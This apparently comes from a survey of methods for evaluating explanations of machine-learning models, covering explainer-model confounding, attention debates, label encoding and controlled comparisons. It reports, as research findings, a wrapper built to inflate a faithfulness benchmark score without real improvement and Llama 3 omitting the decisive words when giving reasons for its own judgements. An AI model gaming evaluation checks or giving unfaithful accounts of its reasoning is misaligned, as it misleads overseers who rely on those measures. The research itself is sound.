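The shuffled curves confirm that the score depends on what the explanation contains. In the label column, which measures something else, a linear model fitted directly to the data had an AUC of 0.883, higher than ALE or LIME, although it did not explain any black box. ALE and PDP change places between the two targets, although Selbæk and Hammer say that both targets rank the explainers in the same order.

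As a further control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves from the black box's own predictions, with no explainer, and allowed each curve to be rescaled. These curves had an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for PDP and ALE and 0.82 for SHAP under the same conditions. They report that the control scored lower than every explainer, but it scored higher than LIME, which had 0.76.

Even this score depends on the model, because adding up separate curves cannot reproduce interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A model with strong interactions therefore gets a low score however good the explainer is. Selbæk and Hammer calculate how much of a model a sum of separate curves can capture and use that as a reference. This reference is a true upper limit only when the features are independent. On the real datasets, 48% of the scores for explainers other than PDP exceeded it.

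The kind of model also affects the score. On synthetic data with strongly correlated features, PDP had an R² of 0.91 for the random forest and 0.89 for gradient boosting, but only 0.62 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the neural network. PDP evaluates models on combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that the support vector machine and neural network give more extreme outputs for these combinations.

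The data can also change which explainer looks best. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, by 0.096 on average, but lost to it by 0.005 on synthetic data with independent features.

### Testing the metrics with damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer then used deliberately damaged explanations to test six metrics, including their own. They added increasing amounts of noise to the curves or shuffled the values, so they knew that the original was better. The other five metrics were:

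- Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation after a small change in the input.
- Infidelity is the error in predicting, from the explanation, how the output responds to random noise in the input.
- Complexity and sparseness measure whether a few features have most of the importance.

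The table shows how often each metric preferred the original. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Metric | Mild noise | Strong noise | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Sparseness | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

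Complexity and sparseness failed throughout, usually giving the damaged explanation a better score. Noise tends to exaggerate a few features at random, which makes an explanation look simpler. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, so the result is mainly a reason not to include them in an overall quality score. Infidelity failed only when values were shuffled. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it responds mostly to the size of the contributions, which shuffling preserves.

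Max-sensitivity detects the jumps in noisy and shuffled curves, but it would also give a perfect score to an explanation that never changed, so its good result is not evidence that it measures faithfulness. Also, every pair in this experiment explained the same model, so even the metrics that did well were tested only on comparisons within one model.

### Ratings by a language model

Ratings of explanations can also change with the model being explained. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five explainers on eight qualities. The explanations concerned four kinds of predictive model, from logistic regression to a neural network.

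The kind of model affected all eight ratings. On a scale where 0 means no effect, its effect was 0.28 for transparency and 0.06 for faithfulness. The choice of explainer had much larger effects, 0.81 and 0.87. Explanations of logistic regression got the highest ratings on both.

The prompt included the type of model being explained, and GPT-5.4, the judge, could not inspect that model's calculations. Its ratings may therefore partly reflect logistic regression's reputation for transparency. For SHAP and LIME, the faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a removal test (a correlation of −0.13), but they were higher for more stable explanations.

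### Which comparisons are safe

Researchers can safely compare explainers on one fixed model if they also keep the test inputs, removal steps and replacement values the same. Differences in the explainers' scores then cannot come from the model's confidence or robustness. One explainer may still score higher for a reason unrelated to explanation quality, so researchers should repeat the test with several replacement values and include a random map and a deliberately damaged one. If the ranking reverses when they fill removed pixels with grey instead of black, they should report both rankings.

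These scores alone are not a reliable way to compare explanations across models. Edin and colleagues warn that even two models with the same architecture and training data can have different highest and lowest possible scores if they start from different random weights. Normalization helps, but these comparisons also require controlling for differences between the models, starting with training data and tuning budget.

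## What changes when the model is its own explanation?

Evaluators can keep the model f fixed and swap the explainer E when they compare post-hoc methods, because LIME and Grad-CAM can explain the same network without altering it. They can't do this with intrinsically interpretable models, because changing the explanation also changes the model.

### Why the swap test breaks

Suppose a linear model scores patients for pneumonia as 2 × fever + 1 × cough, where each symptom counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a patient with both, the explanation is that fever added 2 and cough added 1. To get an explanation in which cough adds 2, someone has to change its weight, which raises the score of every patient with a cough.

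Other interpretable designs have the same problem:

- In a decision tree, a different path means different checks.
- An attention network gives each word of a text a weight and bases its prediction on a weighted sum, so different weights produce a different sum.
- A prototype network classifies an image by its similarity to examples learned in training. Replacing an example changes the similarities.
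- In a concept bottleneck, changing a predicted concept changes what the label depends on.
- A select-then-predict model has a selector that picks a few input features and a predictor that sees only those. If the selection changes, so does the predictor's input.

Experimenters can still describe such a model differently, for instance by running LIME on the linear model instead of listing its weights. But people usually want to know something else, such as whether a prototype network is easier to explain than an ordinary network with Grad-CAM. That comparison changes both f and E, the case Müller and colleagues left out of their scheme.

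### Dividing the credit

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh propose that, for these models, the learned parameters count as part of the model and the explainer is only the procedure that reads them out, for example by listing the weights or drawing the attention map. They admit that the split is artificial, since the same architecture, loss function and parameters produce both the prediction and the explanation.

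This places interpretable models in the first of the three cases that follow from the causal diagram, where only the model learns.

| What training changes | Examples | Effect of training for plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | Linear, attention, rule-based, concept and prototype models; an ordinary network with a fixed post-hoc explainer | The model may learn to use the features that people use |
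| Model and explainer | A classifier and a second network that learns to generate its explanations | A mixture of the other two effects |
| Only the explainer | A surrogate fitted to a finished black box | Explanations look more convincing, including those of wrong predictions |

Suppose a hospital trains an attention-based X-ray classifier and penalizes it whenever its attention falls outside the radiologist's outline. If the training works, the classifier will rely on the lesion instead of a hospital marker in the image. Because only the classifier was trained, the team should report a better classifier, not a better explainer. If a second network also learned to draw the maps, the team would have to freeze one network at a time to find out which had improved. If only the second network learned, the maps might look better while the classifier still relied on the marker.

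Jin and colleagues assume throughout that the explanations are already reasonably faithful. If they are not, the hospital's penalty might only teach the classifier to put its attention on the lesion while still getting the diagnosis from the marker.

### Does a training penalty belong to the model or the explainer?

Developers often make a model interpretable by adding a penalty to its training objective:

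loss = prediction error + λ · complexity of the explanation

Here λ sets how heavily training penalizes complexity. Strictly speaking, the penalty belongs to neither the model nor the explainer, because it applies only during training. But its effects remain in the learned parameters, so under Jin and colleagues' convention they belong to the model.

This convention can give odd results. Suppose a clinic records each patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. One linear model gives each reading a weight of 1, and another gives the first reading a weight of 2 and ignores the second. Their predictions are identical, but a penalty on the number of non-zero weights favours the second model. Under the convention, moving from the first model to the second counts as a change in the model, although the only gain is a shorter explanation.

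A defender of the convention could point out that the models do differ, since they would disagree if the first thermometer broke. But that only shows where the change took place. To find out what the penalty improved, a developer has to train the model with and without it and score the AI task and the explainability task separately.

A model can also be built to do well on a test of its explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with film reviews in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They used a faithfulness score called comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the words highlighted by the explanation are deleted. They wrapped the model in a detector that recognizes whether a review is complete. The original model handles complete reviews, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. When the detector finds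 that the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper sets the confidence in the original label to zero.

Adding a wrapper to the model raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations, a measure of their faithfulness, from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. The wrapper changed only the model, and it made the model no better at classifying reviews and the explanations no more informative. Anyone who trains a model to score well on a faithfulness test therefore needs a different test to evaluate it.

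### Faithful by construction?

An interpretable model's explanation is part of its computation, but it may be only a small part, so these models may not be faithful by construction, though people often say they are. One useful test is to see whether a reader could work out the prediction from the explanation alone.

| Model | Explanation | Can a reader work out the prediction from it? |
|---|---|---|
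| Linear model | Each input's weight times its value | Yes, by adding them up (with any constant) |
| Small decision tree | The path through the checks | Yes, by following it |
| Prototype network | Similarities to learned examples | Only the last step; a neural network computed the similarities |
| Concept bottleneck | Predicted concepts | Only the last step; a neural network predicted the concepts |
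| Select-then-predict model | The selected features | Only the predictor's step, not why the selector chose them |
| Attention network | A weight for each word | No; the reader also needs the vectors that the weights multiply |

Only the first two explanations are exact read-outs, and the claim is sound for those, but a tree with thousands of checks would still be unreadable, even though it would be faithful. The other explanations are partial, so researchers need to test them for faithfulness, as Jin and colleagues recommend for interpretable models generally.

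The attention network shows what a partial read-out can miss. If α₁, α₂ and so on are the attention weights, which add up to 1, the network computes:

prediction = g(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …)

Each vector h represents one word, and g is the final part of the network. In a recurrent network, which reads the text in sequence, each vector can also contain information about the other words. In the extreme case, every h is the same summary of the whole text. The weighted sum then equals that summary regardless of the weights, so the attention map does not affect the prediction.

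### The attention dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for a prediction. They compared the weights with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for a recurrent network but about 0.65 for a simpler one that processed each word separately. This difference would make sense if the recurrent network's vectors mix information from different words.

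Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often barely affected the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was", and the network's output was still 0.01, which meant strongly negative. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible. Changing the weights did alter some predictions, such as when a network had detected diabetes in hospital records.

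Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these experiments separated the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them. The network had learned to produce particular weights during training, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. They also searched each text separately, which made alternatives easier to find.

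Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same kind of network with every attention weight fixed at the same value, a control that Jain and Wallace had lacked. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
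| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention hardly helped on the last two tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them as test cases. If a network does not need attention, shuffling its attention weights cannot reveal much about attention in general. However, the control shows only that a network could do the task without learned attention, which does not prove that a network that had learned attention was ignoring it.

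They then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention. This worked to some extent. On film reviews, one network had an F1 score of 0.906, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this as a warning against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. But the new network is a different model, so each attention map could be faithful to its own network. This evidence is therefore also weaker because the explanation can't be separated from the model.

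The last test in "Attention is not not Explanation" gave the attention weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights clearly contained useful information, but the test does not show how the original network used them, because it compares the simple network's predictions with the true labels. The weights also came from a network that had processed the whole review, so the pattern of words they emphasized could have conveyed that network's prediction.

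The dispute ended without a general answer. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) accepted the negative result for tasks where a network classifies a single text, but reopened the question for attention more broadly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that both sides had relied mainly on experiments, and took a mathematical approach instead.

### How a selector can give away the answer

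Jain and Wallace suggested that a model might be more transparent if it selects a few words and discards the rest, because the selected words are responsible for the output "by construction". But a selector can pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features, regardless of their values, which researchers call label encoding.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with two irrelevant features. A selector reads a patient's full record. It passes on the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and their hair colour if a cold is more likely. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have pneumonia, and the selector judges 90 of the 100 correctly:

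| True diagnosis | Selector passes on height | Selector passes on hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 45 | 5 |
| Cold | 5 | 45 |

The predictor can answer "pneumonia" whenever it receives a height and be right for 90 patients. Someone who knew only a patient's height, and not why the selector chose it, would be right for about 50. The other 40 correct answers come from the choice of feature. The predictor would give the same answers if it received another patient's height each time. The model's high accuracy is therefore no evidence that height matters, and the explanation leaves out the symptoms that the selector used.

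Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can encourage this. They studied models whose selector and predictor are trained together, with a penalty on large selections that was meant to make explanations simpler. If the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under this objective selects at most one feature per case. The penalty therefore rewards the selector for encoding the label in its choice of feature. In a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, for example, the position of one of the 784 pixels is more than enough to signal which of ten digits the image shows.

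### Replacing the predictor

Jethani and colleagues address this by keeping the selected features but giving them to a new predictor, EVAL-X, that has not learned to infer the label from which features were selected. When training EVAL-X, they hide features at random, half of them on average, regardless of the input. The pattern of visible features therefore contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X has to learn from the features' values.

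They also built REAL-X, a select-then-predict model whose own predictor learns in this way. Their control, BASE-X, uses the same optimization method and penalty as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together, as the earlier models L2X and INVASE do. The table shows their accuracy on handwritten digits.

| Model | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
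| L2X, selecting one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given only the single pixel that L2X selected, EVAL-X did little better than guessing among ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training caused this, not the optimization method. REAL-X has an advantage in this test, though, because its selector was optimized using a predictor trained in the same way as EVAL-X.

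An explanation can also score well on EVAL-X without being faithful. Hsia and colleagues took the label that a classifier had predicted for a film review and selected the ten words in the review most strongly associated with that label. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They counted only a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so the selection passed. The score correctly reflects that the words contain evidence about the label, but the method that selected them never examined how the classifier reached its prediction.

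### A definition of encoding

Researchers recognized encoding mostly from examples until Puli and colleagues gave a general definition of it. An explanation encodes if knowing which features the selector chose adds information about the label beyond the values of those features. In the pneumonia example, knowing a patient's height leaves the probability of pneumonia at 50%, but also knowing that the selector chose height raises it to 90%.

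The definition also covers subtler cases in which the selected features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative for these patients. A selector that shows the right image but not the troponin result leaves out the reason that image was selected.

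A small calculation shows why this is hard to detect. Let a, b and c be coin flips with values 0 or 1. The label equals a 90% of the time when c = 1, and equals b 90% of the time when c = 0. A selector shows whichever of a and b matters, but never shows c.

Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. Given only this value, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c = 1) and 0.5 (if c = 0). Knowing that the selector chose a raises it to 0.9, so the explanation encodes. EVAL-X would still be right 90% of the time by guessing the more likely label, the same accuracy it would have with all three inputs. Its accuracy doesn't reveal the encoding, but its probabilities do, since it assigns 0.7 where 0.9 is correct.

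Jethani and colleagues' own experiments contain a similar case. On one artificial dataset, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered, while L2X selected it only 24.3% of the time. EVAL-X's accuracy was almost the same for both, at 68.6% and 68.4%.

Puli and colleagues proved that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score, calculated from probabilities, never encodes. But when an explanation may include only a few features, one that encodes can score higher than one that does not. In the coin example, the encoding selector has an average log-probability of −0.44, which is better than the −0.61 of a selector that always shows *a*.

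REAL-X also encoded when it could select only one part of an image. Puli and colleagues made images with two animal pictures and a colour that determined which picture set the label. REAL-X always selected the picture that set the label and never the colour. The researchers also found that the language model Llama 3 left out deciding words when it selected the reasons for its own judgements.

Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

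STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the label in the choice of features, given their values)

With a large enough α, every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one. Puli and colleagues used α = 20. On the animal images, an explanation that showed the relevant picture but not the colour scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for one that always showed the same picture. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the first −0.87 and the second −0.61.

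Whether that reversal is an improvement depends on what the user needs. The fixed picture determines the label only when the colour indicates that picture, so someone who wants to see the evidence in a particular image may prefer the explanation that encodes. An explanation can also avoid encoding without being informative, for example by always showing the same meaningless pixel. STRIPE-X relies on estimated probabilities, and errors in these can make a sound explanation appear to encode.

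The result also depends on which labels the experimenter uses. With true diagnoses, EVAL-X and STRIPE-X measure what the selected features reveal about the disease. Puli and colleagues point out that someone who wants to explain a model should instead use labels that the model generates.

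## How should a controlled comparison of interpretable models be designed?

In the May 2023 version of their paper, Jin and colleagues say that researchers should evaluate intrinsically interpretable models in "a controlled experimental setting", so that the model and its explanation do not confound each other. They allow localization scores to be used to compare such a model with baseline models if everything else stays the same, but not to compare explanations. They give no protocol, and do not specify the baseline or how to keep everything else the same when changing the explanation also changes the model.

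Researchers already use six designs that can fill this gap. None is sufficient alone.

| Design | What stays fixed | What a difference shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model against a black-box twin | Data, backbone and tuning budget | Effect of choosing the interpretable model | Mixes model and explanation if each model has its own explainer |
| Built-in against post-hoc explanation of the same weights | Model, predictions and test inputs | Effect of the explanation | Does not show whether the interpretable model was worth building |
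| Removing the interpretability component | The rest of the architecture and training | What the component contributes | Removal often changes several things at once |
| Matched accuracy | Performance on the AI task | Differences that better predictions cannot explain | Matching usually requires unequal training |
| Negative controls | The procedure, but with a meaningless explanation | The score that a meaningless explanation can get | Passing does not prove that an explanation is faithful |
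| Identical predictions with different explanations | Predictions and cases | Effect of the explanation on people | Does not test faithfulness |

### The black-box twin

A black-box twin is an ordinary model with the same backbone (the main body of the network), training data and tuning budget as the interpretable model. Comparing the two models shows how much interpretability reduces accuracy on the AI task.

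The right design for the twin is not always obvious. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced image networks whose layers reduce their output when their weights do not line up with the input. For a given image, the network is equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixel values, so a saliency map can directly show each pixel's contribution to a class score. The contributions add up exactly to the score only if the network has no bias terms.

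A follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), compares a B-cos version of the network ResNet-50 with two ordinary versions, one with biases and one trained without them. The B-cos version classified 75.9% of test photographs correctly, which was 0.2 percentage points below the published accuracy of the ordinary version with biases and 2.4 points above the version without them. The paper describes the comparison with the bias-free version as the fair one, and that comparison does isolate the effect of the new layers. But an exact explanation requires removing the biases, so someone deciding whether to adopt a B-cos network should look at the 0.2-point loss.

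In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and ranked them mainly by predictive performance. They argue that interpretability can't be compared consistently across different kinds of model. For example, the number of weights in a linear model and the size of a decision tree have no common scale. Comparing only predictive performance avoids confounding, but it leaves the explainability task unevaluated.

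Researchers who also want to compare explanations should first apply the same post-hoc explainer to both models, because Jin and colleagues' condition is that everything except the model stays the same. Comparing the interpretable model's built-in explanation with a post-hoc explanation of the twin breaks this condition, since the explanation method changes along with the model.

### Two explanations of the same weights

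Experimenters can add a post-hoc explanation to an interpretable model and compare that explanation with the model's built-in one. Because both explain the same model, any difference in their scores comes from the explanations.

If a model is fully readable, experimenters can also use its explanation as the correct answer and grade post-hoc explainers against it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) did this with data on 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. Its glass-box model, an explainable boosting machine, estimates whether a person has had a heart attack by adding up the separate effects of single features and pairs of features, so it provides an exact ranking of each feature's overall importance.

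The table shows how well the post-hoc rankings agreed with this exact ranking. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are two ways to compute SHAP explanations, and XGBoost is a black box made of many decision trees.

| Explainer | Model it explained | τ |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | Glass-box model | 0.724 |
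| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | Glass-box model | 0.870 |
| LIME | Glass-box model | About 0.63 |
| TreeSHAP | XGBoost | 0.884 |

The first three rows keep the model fixed, so their shortfalls cannot come from a difference between models. The TreeSHAP row explains a different model, XGBoost, so its shortfall could mean that TreeSHAP is inexact or that XGBoost weighs the features differently. It still has the highest τ, even though it explains the wrong model. The two models learned from the same data and made very similar predictions, so an explanation of one can look like a good explanation of the other.

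LIME did not improve with more samples, which suggests that it measures a different kind of importance from the glass-box ranking, rather than the same kind with too much noise. The overlap score that Bin Tareaf and colleagues report, 0.45 (shared features divided by all features on either list), implies that LIME found about six of the ten most important features, although they say it misidentified roughly half. The test covers only overall rankings, so an explainer could do well on it and still be wrong about individual patients.

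Comparing explainers on a fixed model can also show how much they disagree. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME and SHAP to one neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. The correlation between the two feature rankings was −0.137.

Comparing explanations of the same weights can also unfairly favor the built-in explanation. The post-hoc explainer may be designed for ordinary networks and may work badly on an unusual architecture.

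### Splitting the difference between two systems

Suppose researchers score explanations of an interpretable model and its twin on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Interpretable model | Black-box twin |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in explanation | 0.70 | Cannot exist |
| Post-hoc explanation | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A paper that compared the two systems as people would normally use them would report 0.70 against 0.50. The third score makes it possible to split the gap:

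0.70 − 0.50 = (0.70 − 0.62) + (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.08 + 0.12

The built-in explanation scores 0.08 higher than the post-hoc one on the same model. The other 0.12 of the 0.20 difference comes from changing the model while using the same explainer. Crediting the whole difference to the built-in explanation would overstate its advantage by a factor of 2.5.

The fourth cell must stay empty because the twin has no built-in explanation. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the interaction, which is how much the advantage of the built-in explanation depends on the model. If the missing score were x, the interaction would be:

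(0.70 − 0.62) − (x − 0.50)

The 0.08 applies only to this interpretable model, and the 0.12 only to this post-hoc explainer. If another explainer scored 0.68 on the interpretable model and 0.50 on the twin, the split would be 0.02 and 0.18. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with several explainers.

The 0.12 is also harder to interpret than the 0.08. If the score measures localization, the difference may arise because the interpretable model relies more on the marked region or because the explainer suits that model better. If the score measures faithfulness, the difference may come from the models' confidence or their robustness to damaged inputs.

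B-cos networks provide real examples of this split. *B-cos Alignment* uses the grid pointing game with nine photographs, so a map that spreads relevance evenly scores 11%. The post-hoc explainer was Integrated Gradients. The last two columns show the split in percentage points.

| Backbone | Built-in, B-cos | Post-hoc, B-cos | Post-hoc, twin | Due to explanation | Due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
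| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% | 26.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| DenseNet-169 | 91.8% | 42.5% | 24.1% | 49.3 | 18.4 |

The total gap was similar for all three backbones (63 to 68 points), but the split between the model and the explanation varied. Across the 11 backbones tested this way, the explanation accounted for 41% to 73% of the gap. A longer training recipe also changed the split for ResNet-50, increasing the explanation's part to 41.0 points and reducing the model's part to 17.6.

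Integrated Gradients is a weak baseline here because it does poorly in the grid pointing game on ordinary networks, so a stronger explainer could change the split. *B-cos Networks* tested seven post-hoc explainers, including Grad-CAM and LIME, and found that the built-in explanation outperformed all of them on every B-cos network. The choice of Integrated Gradients may therefore affect the size of the built-in explanation's advantage, but it isn't the only reason for that advantage.

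*B-cos LM* (2025) covers the same three cells for language models. On a test that deletes the words an explanation ranks highest, the built-in explanations scored an average of 14.63 points higher than the best post-hoc explanations of conventional models. Like the 0.20 in the example, that figure is the total difference between the two systems. The built-in explanations also beat post-hoc explanations of the same B-cos models, which is the evidence about the explanations themselves.

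### Removing the interpretability component

Researchers can also train a model with and without the part meant to make it interpretable, then explain both versions in the same way. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network with uniform attention.

Where possible, researchers should vary the strength of the component instead of just switching it off. B-cos networks have a setting, B, that controls how strongly each layer penalizes weights that do not line up with the input. At B = 1 there is no penalty, but researchers can still produce the map the same way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, 93.8% at B = 1.25 and 92.4% at B = 2.5, while localization improved as B increased. A steady trend is stronger evidence than a single difference, because one unusual training run is unlikely to produce it.

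Here the map-making procedure stayed the same, so the result shows that the penalty improved the model's maps by changing its weights. It does not show that this kind of map is better than a post-hoc one.

Many components do several things at once. El-Mahmoud and colleagues modified LIME so that its altered inputs obey the rules of network traffic. In six settings, standard LIME had selected the same top features on every run. With the modified version, the average overlap between runs fell to 0.575. But the modified version both samples inputs differently and repairs those that break a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, they would also need to test each change alone.

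### Matching accuracy

A model that has learned its task better may also have better explanations, so researchers can control for performance by comparing models that perform equally well.

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, made such a comparison using the ParityTransformer, a language model that passes information through a small number of active features at each layer. They trained ordinary models until their prediction error was within 1% of the ParityTransformer's. They then extracted features from the ordinary models with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity with a few active features at a time. The ParityTransformer's built-in features did at least as well as the extracted ones at detecting concepts in text, and better in tests that changed features to steer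 the model.

Matching the models' performance meant training them on different amounts of text. The larger ParityTransformer, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on 20 billion tokens (pieces of words), while its twin needed only 3.0 billion to reach a similar error. The built-in features may therefore be better partly because their model was trained on almost seven times as much text. Mack and colleagues estimate that a ParityTransformer of this size costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability.

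It would help to add a second twin, so that one matches the interpretable model's performance and the other is trained on the same amount of data. If the interpretable model's built-in features beat the features from both twins, neither better predictions nor more training data is likely to fully account for the advantage.

Two models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. For example, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they make their mistakes on different ones. Researchers should therefore also report explanation scores for the cases where both models make the same prediction, although these cases are probably easier than average.

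### Negative controls

A negative control is a version of the experiment that should score poorly, such as one that uses a meaningless explanation. If the meaningless explanation scores well, a good score for the real explanation is weak evidence of its quality.

Several controls test concept bottlenecks for leakage, where the concept layer passes on information about the label that the concepts themselves do not contain.

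- **Shuffled concepts.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers randomly reassign the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. If the model relies on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, which is 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.
- **Irrelevant concepts.** Researchers can keep only the concepts that are known to be irrelevant to the label and see how much accuracy remains. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this to the whole concept layer. It adds concepts one at a time, starting with the one least correlated with the label, and checks at each step whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true concept values do. Any excess counts as leakage.
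- **Random concepts.** *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) includes a dummy model whose "concepts" are purely random. After the researchers removed the 10% of concepts that mattered most, it was still about 90% accurate on a set of flower photographs and 20% accurate on a set with a hundred classes.

The dummy model shows that a model can predict well from a layer of "concepts" that mean nothing. The paper also treats a slow loss of accuracy as a sign of leakage. That inference is less certain, because if two genuine concepts nearly always occur together, removing one will hardly affect accuracy even if nothing leaks.

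A simple control for saliency maps is to pair each image with another image's map and recompute the score. In chest X-rays, the lungs are always in roughly the same place, so a map from another patient may still overlap well with a lung outline. If the swapped maps score 0.60 and the correct ones 0.65, most of the score does not depend on the individual patient.

### Identical predictions with different explanations

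When a claim is about people, researchers can show all participants the same predictions and vary only the explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomized experiments that did this, with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but everyone saw all eight. The two-feature formula was:

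price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. This is too high because the model doesn't account for how odd it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms. The researchers wanted to know whether people who could see the formula would be better at correcting the mistake.

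| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original prices | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices one-tenth as high | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001); no detectable difference with it (p = 0.996) |

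In the first two experiments, participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output better than all the others did. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers suggest that the formula gave people too much information, so they overlooked the unusual layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because the harm disappeared when a warning pointed out the layout. For a smaller and even stranger apartment in the same experiment, the warning may only have reduced the harm (p = 0.10).

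The comparison between formula and black box is clean because both used exactly the same model. The comparison between two and eight features is less clean because those were different models, and the researchers had to select apartments for which the rounded predictions agreed. The predictions differed for one unusual apartment, so the researchers could not compare the two models on it.

In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave initial estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned the formula. In the final version, the researchers therefore collected all the initial estimates before introducing the model.

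The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered only one kind of task. The formula was a completely faithful explanation in every experiment, so the experiments tested how people used it, not whether it was correct.

A group with no explanation is not always a good control, because reading an explanation takes time and attention even if it is useless. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) added a placebo explanation. Participants solved chess puzzles, and after a mistake an assistant recommended the best move. One group got no explanation, a second got an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved new puzzles without help.

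| Explanation | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.129 |

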